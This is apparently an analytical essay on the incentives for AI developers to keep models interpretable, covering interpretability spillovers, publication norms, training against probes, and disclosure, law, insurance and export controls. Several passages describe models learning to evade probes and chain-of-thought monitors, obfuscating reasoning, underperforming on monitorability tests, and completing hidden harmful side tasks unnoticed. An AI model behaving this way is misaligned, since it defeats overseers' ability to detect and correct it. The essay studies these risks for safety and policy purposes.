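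| Task | Guessing | S4D (state space) | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after a marker | 5.0 | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Recall from pairs | 25.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The researchers concluded that existing state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component records recent tokens, another can hold a token in memory for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by signals from the input lets the model make comparisons.

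H3 also outperformed older state space models on real text. On a collection of web pages, it had a perplexity of 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for those models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6.

Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 into a design called Hyena. They again chose test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and used them to identify the properties that make attention effective. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20 per cent less computing. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, its basic operation ran 100 times faster than highly optimised attention.

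There is good evidence that interpretability influenced the designs of H3 and Hyena. Both papers acknowledge it. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post from April 2023, also reports that the researchers behind two capability papers confirmed induction heads were a core motivation, and its description fits H3 and Hyena.

The evidence that interpretability was necessary is much weaker. Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, an existing method for reducing the computation attention requires, and some of their model's speed came from a better algorithm for running it on modern chips. Other researchers might have found the same weaknesses by trial and error. The designs also did not clearly change the race between frontier developers. Poli and colleagues tested Hyena on language only in models with fewer than a billion weights, and nearly all frontier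 models were still transformers in 2025.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims a broader influence for the field, crediting long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". It concedes that much of this work relied on intuition and informal experiments instead of the structured analysis that most interpretability researchers do. If such work counts as interpretability research, spillovers are common, but they come largely from work that engineers would have done anyway to improve their models.

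Spillovers give a company a reason to fund interpretability, but they don't commit the company to building readable models. It can use an insight about attention to build a faster model that is harder to understand. Even if an insight leads to a more readable design, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* predicts that developers will later make the design less readable as they modify it by trial and error.

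### Should researchers publish such findings?

Safety researchers disagree about whether to publish findings that might have spillovers. The case for publishing is that making AI safe will probably take many people, who can't build on work they haven't seen. Publication also exposes mistakes and helps newcomers find the field.

On the other hand, nobody can take back an idea once it is public, and most people who read a machine learning paper care more about improving AI than about making it safe. A few findings do most of the good and most of the harm, so five harmless papers are little evidence about the risk of publishing a sixth that explains something fundamental. According to the post, the good and the harm also probably grow together, so the lack of major spillovers so far may only mean that interpretability is not yet good enough to be of much use.

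As a compromise, it proposes matching the audience to the risk. If a finding could greatly improve performance, researchers would first share it with a few trusted people. They could widely publish a new probe or another example of a known kind of circuit, since such work rarely suggests a better architecture.

The post collects opinions from researchers who disagree about how much caution is needed. One wants the field to establish confidentiality agreements before it makes a dangerous discovery. Nanda thinks choosing what to research matters more than choosing whether to publish, because work that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. He opposes secrecy and expects good interpretability research to help both safety and performance, with a better balance between the two than most research aimed at performance. Stephen Casper notes that many techniques for making networks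 readable also make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. One reader, commenting on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, argues that researchers should hold back work they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, but that this applies to all AI research, so interpretability needs no special rule.

A company may withhold a finding about attention out of caution, to slow the development of dangerous AI, or out of self-interest, to stop competitors from copying a faster model. In both cases, outsiders see no paper. One way to tell the motives apart would be to check whether the company uses the finding in its own products. If it does, the capability is already in use, and secrecy has only kept rivals and outside safety researchers from learning about the finding.

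### Training a model on the signal used to inspect it

A company with a working probe will be tempted to penalise its model in training whenever the probe raises an alarm. The coding assistant might then learn to report honestly, or to misreport in a way the probe can't detect.

A fall in the number of alarms could mean that the assistant makes fewer false reports or that the probe misses more of them. Suppose the assistant makes false reports in 100 of 10,000 sessions and the probe catches 90 of them. After training, the probe raises only 9 alarms in the same number of sessions. The assistant may now make 10 false reports, of which the probe still catches 90 per cent, or it may still make 100, of which the probe catches 9 per cent. The company could find out which by rerunning the tests from 1,000 sessions, where it would expect about one false report in the first case and ten in the second.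 The company has no such check for a hidden motive that has not yet affected the model's behaviour.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) reports that light training against a chain-of-thought monitor helped, but heavy training made the chain of thought uninformative about misbehaviour. Some safety researchers call training on an interpretability signal "the most forbidden technique", because it can make the signal useless for finding out what went wrong.

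Goodfire nevertheless made such training a central part of its research agenda, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers currently train by guesswork. They choose data, train the model, test it, and then adjust and try again if they dislike the result. The model also learns things from the data that nobody intended to teach it.

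Goodfire gives the example of training a model on mathematics problems whose solutions are written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break down the gradient, the change each example would make to the model, into labelled parts such as arithmetic and pirate speech. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns it another way, but Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection work. If this worked for deception, developers could stop a model from learning it instead of hoping to catch it afterwards.

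Goodfire proposes two safeguards against a model learning to fool the probe. The first is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which reads what the model in training has written. The model in training can't change the copy's activations directly, so it can influence the probe only through its text. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. That is encouraging, but hidden intentions are much harder to verify than hallucinations, which people can often check against the facts.

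The other safeguard is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Developers use the training tools constantly, so they need tools that take little compute, such as autoencoders. They need to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so they can use slower methods for that, such as AI agents that investigate the model's activations.

This helps only if the tools have different weaknesses. If two tools each miss 10 per cent of deceptive behaviour and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. If they miss the same behaviour, the full 10 per cent will go undetected, and training may push the model towards it. Goodfire acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions about how networks store information. It calls its proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them to train a frontier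 model.

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion, one critic argues that choosing among the parts of a gradient is safe only if the developer understands all of them, because otherwise training pushes the unwanted behaviour into the parts nobody understands. Another participant thinks some form of training on internal signals could be safe, but that finding it would probably take quite different research from Goodfire's. He compares the idea with human compassion. People feel rewarded when they believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in the brain's own model of the world, yet compassion doesn't usually wear away with age.

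Commercial incentives favour interpretability tools used in training over those reserved for testing. A tool used in training measurably improves the product. A reserved tool costs money on every release, brings in nothing if the model passes, and causes a delay if the model fails. A company under pressure could easily start training on the reserved tool, and the next model would then score better on that tool's tests whether or not the model had become safer.

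## Which rules, agreements or subsidies could change the incentives?

Under the decision rule, the invented company drops its readable property because keeping it is worth $50 million (G + hH) but costs $80 million (C + L). To change the decision, a measure has to raise the company's own gain from readability (G), make it bear a larger share of the harm (h), pay some of its direct costs (C), or reduce the $60 million it would lose to rivals (L). Industry norms, laws and export controls all affect the loss to rivals, which makes up most of the $80 million.

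### Industry norms

A norm of keeping models readable would bring L close to zero if every developer followed it. The Frontier Model Forum came close to stating such a norm in its January 2026 brief. The Forum asked developers, "all else equal", to prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability methods give similar insight. It also suggested that a developer might turn down an algorithm that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

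The Forum chose not to recommend that companies publish this reasoning. If customers and journalists could read every chain of thought, a company would have a reason to train its models to write more presentable ones, which would be less informative to a monitor.

The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) takes the opposite view. Users of OpenAI's o3 model tended to see only a sanitised summary of its reasoning, and the post argues that hiding the rest determines whether the people who depend on a model and the auditors who evaluate it can understand it. Giving auditors the full text in confidence would answer the objection for them, because a company is under little pressure to tidy up text that stays private, but users would still have only the summary.

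The words "all else equal" are a bigger weakness, because they make the preference decisive only when readability has no downside. In the invented example, it means losing $60 million in business. The Forum also accepts that other considerations may override its advice. Its example is process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, and which might make models safer even though it involves training the chain of thought. A developer could claim a similar exception for a design that performs much better.

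So when Astra appeared, OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, had not clearly broken anything, and the brief set no penalty if it had. The norm may still have had some effect. OpenAI published the kind of tests the Forum had asked for and said it had limited its looping. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Mowshowitz as writing that the technique risked "a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to establish". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have looped more, or published less, without that taboo.

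Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reputation can partly substitute for penalties. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This raises G in the decision rule. However, Amodei is describing his own company's success, and the mechanism works only if recruits can see who follows the practice. At present, they would mostly have to rely on a company's own claims about how readable its models are.

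### Disclosure

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies regularly disclose the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The disclosures would also cover prototypes that never leave the company, partly because a company can abandon a design more cheaply at that stage.

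Outside experts would see the unredacted results of the company's monitorability tests, run their own tests and publish their findings, perhaps every six months. In one such test, the experts give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then check whether it can finish the side task without a monitor catching it. They would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then train the model to evade the monitor. Without that training, a model that deliberately underperformed on the test could look easier to monitor than it is.

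Each company would also publish a policy on trade-offs between performance and monitorability, and disclose roughly how much of its research goes into designs that could let models reason without writing out their steps.

In a companion document, Redwood Research turns opaque serial depth, an idea from Google DeepMind, into a number. It counts the elementary steps on the longest path through a model that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

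D = layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where w is how many activations each layer passes on for each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If w is 8,192 and n is 131,072, the bracket comes to 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. Three invented models with these dimensions compare as follows:

| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, each run once | 8,600 |
| 100 layers, each run twice | 17,200 |
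| 100 layers, with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 8,600,000 |

According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The looped model in the table slightly exceeds this figure, while the latent-reasoning model's depth is about 500 times it. A developer can calculate the depth before training starts, when the design is still easy to change.

Companies will object that their designs are trade secrets. Redwood concedes that reporting would reveal some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it. It suggests that a company could reveal less by stating its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's. It also suggests that an outside organisation could verify the figure without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

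A subtler objection is that a report showing a deep model to be very capable would advertise looping to rivals. The Information's story had already done that for Astra, but rivals would learn something new from a report on unreleased prototypes. Delaying some results might reduce this drawback of disclosure.

Disclosure changes a company's decision only if somebody reacts to it, because it doesn't forbid anything. Customers and recruits could favour readable models, which raises G. Rivals could check whether others are keeping to an agreement, which is a condition for cooperation in the theory of repeated games. Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth serves neither purpose, because outsiders can't check it.

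thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Because OpenAI had linked lower perplexity to better unwritten reasoning, the measure would track one cause of declining monitorability, but it would miss architectural changes such as looping.

### What the law already requires

Europe has gone furthest towards requiring developers to report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report this, and Constantin writes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to report it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Signatories therefore have to tell the office when a design like Astra's makes reasoning harder to monitor. But signing is voluntary, and reporting to a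 regulator doesn't by itself inform customers or rivals.

American state laws do even less to require interpretability. NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, as functionally the same as the laws California and New York passed in late 2025. The bill would require developers with revenues above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they apply industry standards, measure their models' capabilities and the chance of a catastrophe, and respond to safety incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to study a model's activations or keep its reasoning readable.

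Illinois adds outside audits to verify that companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. A coalition of start-ups called the audits an expensive requirement, although the revenue threshold exempts small companies. Another limit matters more for interpretability: an auditor can hold a company only to what it promised. An auditor can check a developer's commitment to keep opaque serial depth below some level, but a developer that expects the audit may prefer not to make any commitment.

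In April 2025, Amodei thought the law should require no more than disclosure, which would let companies learn from one another's methods. He wrote that interpretability was so immature that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". By June 2026 he wanted the government to go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These tests concern what a model can do, so a developer could pass them without understanding how the model works.

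### Binding rules

Because norms are weak, laws might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom, as Mowshowitz suggests. A law with penalties also binds developers that would have broken a norm, which can leave all developers better off. In the earlier two-company example, each company earns nothing if both drop the readable property and $30 million if both keep it. If a law makes both keep it, and foreign companies outside the law take $20 million of business from each, each still earns $10 million. If the foreign companies take $40 million from each, each loses $10 million and has a reason to fight the law.

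OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the Illinois bill, which is consistent with this reasoning. Transformer suggests a simpler explanation, which is that they expect compliance to be easy.

By the end of November 2026, federal legislation had largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though President Trump can still veto what they pass. Several proposals are waiting:

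- The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports. Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe it alongside the AI Kill Switch Act, under which certain developers would have to be able to shut their systems down.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently prohibit AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would also create a federal department to approve advanced models, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.
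- Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, on the strength of an independent evaluator's assessment. It would also override some state laws. The blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the federal standard it offers in exchange is too weak.
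- Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five principles for legislation. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them, developers would have to assess risks before training or internally using advanced models, submit to tests that could lead the government to block a model, admit evaluators with "employee-like access", wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet safety thresholds before going further.

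None of these accounts describes a limit on how much a model may reason without writing its reasoning out, or a duty to keep an interpretability method that works. A law could still protect interpretability indirectly. An evaluator with the power to recommend blocking a model might refuse to vouch for one whose reasoning nobody can follow. A compulsory wait would also reduce the time developers lose to audits. If every developer has to wait 60 days before using its new model for further research, a developer can spend eight weeks of that time on an audit without its research falling behind its rivals'.

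Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October it has given six researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to improve future ones. Under the decision rule, we would expect a company to wait less time alone (14 days) than when every company waits (60 to 90 days), because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

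Casar replied to Amodei that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would not affect interpretability in models below that threshold, including the ones customers use now. It would also require a way to tell which models are uncontrollable, which today's interpretability methods can't reliably do.

### Would a rule lock in a weak method?

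A law requiring a chain of thought might preserve a method that better ones will soon overtake. The field's history makes this a serious objection. A lawmaker who asked in 2024 for the best-known interpretability technique would probably have heard about sparse autoencoders, but Google DeepMind gave them a lower priority the next year. Legislation is also slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

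A legal cap on depth could forbid a harmless design and permit a model whose reasoning nobody can read, even if it used a definition as careful as Redwood Research's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, scores high on Redwood's measure because it performs a long series of very small calculations, which Redwood considers a flaw in the definition rather than a danger. The measure also doesn't account for training that makes a model's written reasoning illegible.

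Lawmakers could instead require a result and leave the method to the developer. A rule might require a monitor to catch a given share of harmful behaviour in tests, whether it reads text, activations or both. A developer could then give up the chain of thought once a probe worked as well, much as the Forum's brief allows. But there is no agreement on how to measure monitorability or which tasks to use, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

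Combining the two avoids some of the faults of each. Under Redwood's proposal, a large increase in depth could trigger an outside review, and the developer's published policy would state what evidence would show the new design is still monitorable. Under a law built this way, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to undergo a review but could pass it. The law would still need a date for revising the depth measure, because developers will look for designs that score well on it without being readable.

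Liability is an alternative that doesn't require lawmakers to choose a method. It raises h, the share of the harm that the developer bears. But it could also discourage readable reasoning, which can be used as evidence against the developer. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasoned in activations instead of text, a victim would have had more trouble showing what went wrong, and the developer might have paid less. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability.

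A company that gives up readability could therefore lower both its h and its costs. Courts or lawmakers could remove this advantage by presuming a developer at fault if it chose a design that left no usable record. The developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence, including evidence from interpretability tools, which would make those tools useful in court.

### Public money

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes three ways for the US government to pay for interpretability. First, the government would make it a strategic priority in its national AI research plan, then fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. Second, agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations, under which government experts look for security flaws in a model and the researchers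 try to find and fix the causes. Third, agencies would prefer systems that people can understand when buying AI for important uses.

Grants and tax credits lower only C, so their effect is limited. In the invented example, even if a grant paid all $20 million of direct costs, the company would still drop the property, because the $60 million loss to rivals exceeds the $50 million benefit. Research money is better suited to probes and other tools that don't slow the model down, and to work that no company has a commercial reason to do. The national plan could sensibly include such work, because its priorities are supposed to cover research that industry neglects for lack of immediate returns. However, a subsidy to a developer may partly replace money it would have spent anyway, as Tsoy found for safety data.

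Government purchases raise G, so they could also protect a readable model. The memo suggests counting the risks of an opaque system as part of its cost. Suppose an agency receives a bid of $10 million for an opaque model and one of $11 million for a readable model that does the same job. If the agency estimates that not understanding the opaque model will cost it $2 million in extra testing and failures, the opaque model's total cost is $12 million, and the readable model is cheaper. Such contracts would change the choice of the company in the decision rule only if they added more than $30 million to its profit.

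The agency needs to know which model is more readable, but according to the memo, nobody can yet rank developers' interpretability efforts. Without a ranking, the government might reward whichever developer presents its work best. The memo proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, start developing measures, although it says this may be premature. The lack of a ranking is a good reason to pay for measurement before paying a premium for readable models.

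The memo's purpose is also broader than safety, because it is meant to help agencies use powerful AI with justified confidence, including in the military. An agency will more readily buy a tool that helps it trust a model sooner than a finding that it should not use the model. Research agreements would protect unwelcome findings better if they let researchers publish them, or at least share them with other agencies.

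### Insurers and auditors

Private companies could demand evidence about a model's internal workings without waiting for a law. Sengupta and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs argue that interpretability could supply evidence for audits, certification, insurance and purchasing contracts. A certifier could change a model's activations in a standard way and check whether a circuit responds as it did in the previous version. An auditor could use permanent logs to trace a decision to the parts of the model that produced it. An insurer could examine the robustness of the circuits behind a model's safe behaviour and look for known patterns of deception.

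Insurance can change the company's decision because it turns a possible future loss into a bill the company pays now. Suppose the law makes the company in our example pay 30 per cent of the harm it causes and requires it to insure against that. Readability prevents $200 million of expected harm, so an insurer would expect $60 million less in claims from the readable model and could charge that much less. The company's benefit from readability would then rise from $30 million to $90 million, more than the $80 million it costs, so the company would keep the model readable.

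An insurer that can't tell the two models apart will charge the same for both, so there is no discount. The insured company then has less reason to prevent harm than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for it. Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer has good evidence for telling the models apart. It also can't replace liability, because an insurer has no financial reason to care about harm that nobody can sue over.

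Sengupta and colleagues admit that the evidence could be "explanation theater", meaning convincing accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny, and could give auditors false confidence. For example, SHAP is a widely used method that estimates how much each input affected a decision. A developer can build a model that discriminates on a sensitive attribute while SHAP attributes its decisions to harmless attributes. Methods that trace a model's computations are harder to manipulate, but they need scarce experts and a lot of computing, and have not scaled to frontier models.

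For now, embedding outside evaluators in a company is probably more useful than issuing a certificate. METR's researchers at Anthropic could learn of a finding that the company had decided not to publish, or notice that a release team had ignored a probe's results. OpenAI has also said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. Their value as a safeguard depends on what they are allowed to examine and whether they may tell anyone what they find.

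### Can a national lead buy time?

Export controls affect a different part of L, the business and strategic advantage that American companies would lose to foreign rivals. In April 2025, Amodei argued that well-enforced limits on selling advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could then use some of that lead to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached that point together, he thought, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

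By Amodei's own estimates, the lead might not be long enough. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, or roughly 2030 to 2035, and thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A lead of one or two years would close only part of that three-to-nine-year gap, unless the research went faster, as Anthropic's goal for 2027 requires. Still, a year can matter in a young field, and Amodei pointed out that researchers had learned to find millions of concepts in a model and trace some of its reasoning within about a year.

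A harder problem is that no company has to use the lead to work on interpretability. Export controls hold back Chinese companies, but they don't reduce competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the invented company would lose the whole $60 million to American rivals, a lead over China doesn't change its decision. Amodei conceded much of this in a footnote. He doubted that companies could slow down even within democracies, given the economic value of AI, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought that only truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

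That makes the plan partly circular, because companies would need the evidence before they agreed to spend time looking for it. They could avoid this problem by starting with research that doesn't slow them down. An accident could also provide the evidence first, as OpenAI's breaches did in the summer of 2026.

Export controls make more sense alongside a domestic rule. If the rule binds every American developer, none loses ground to another by complying, and a lead over China limits what they lose abroad, which makes it easier to comply. Amodei now combines the two. In his autumn 2026 plan, he asks governments and industry in democracies to govern the pace of AI together, and asks the United States to keep its export controls while seeking an understanding with China on safety.
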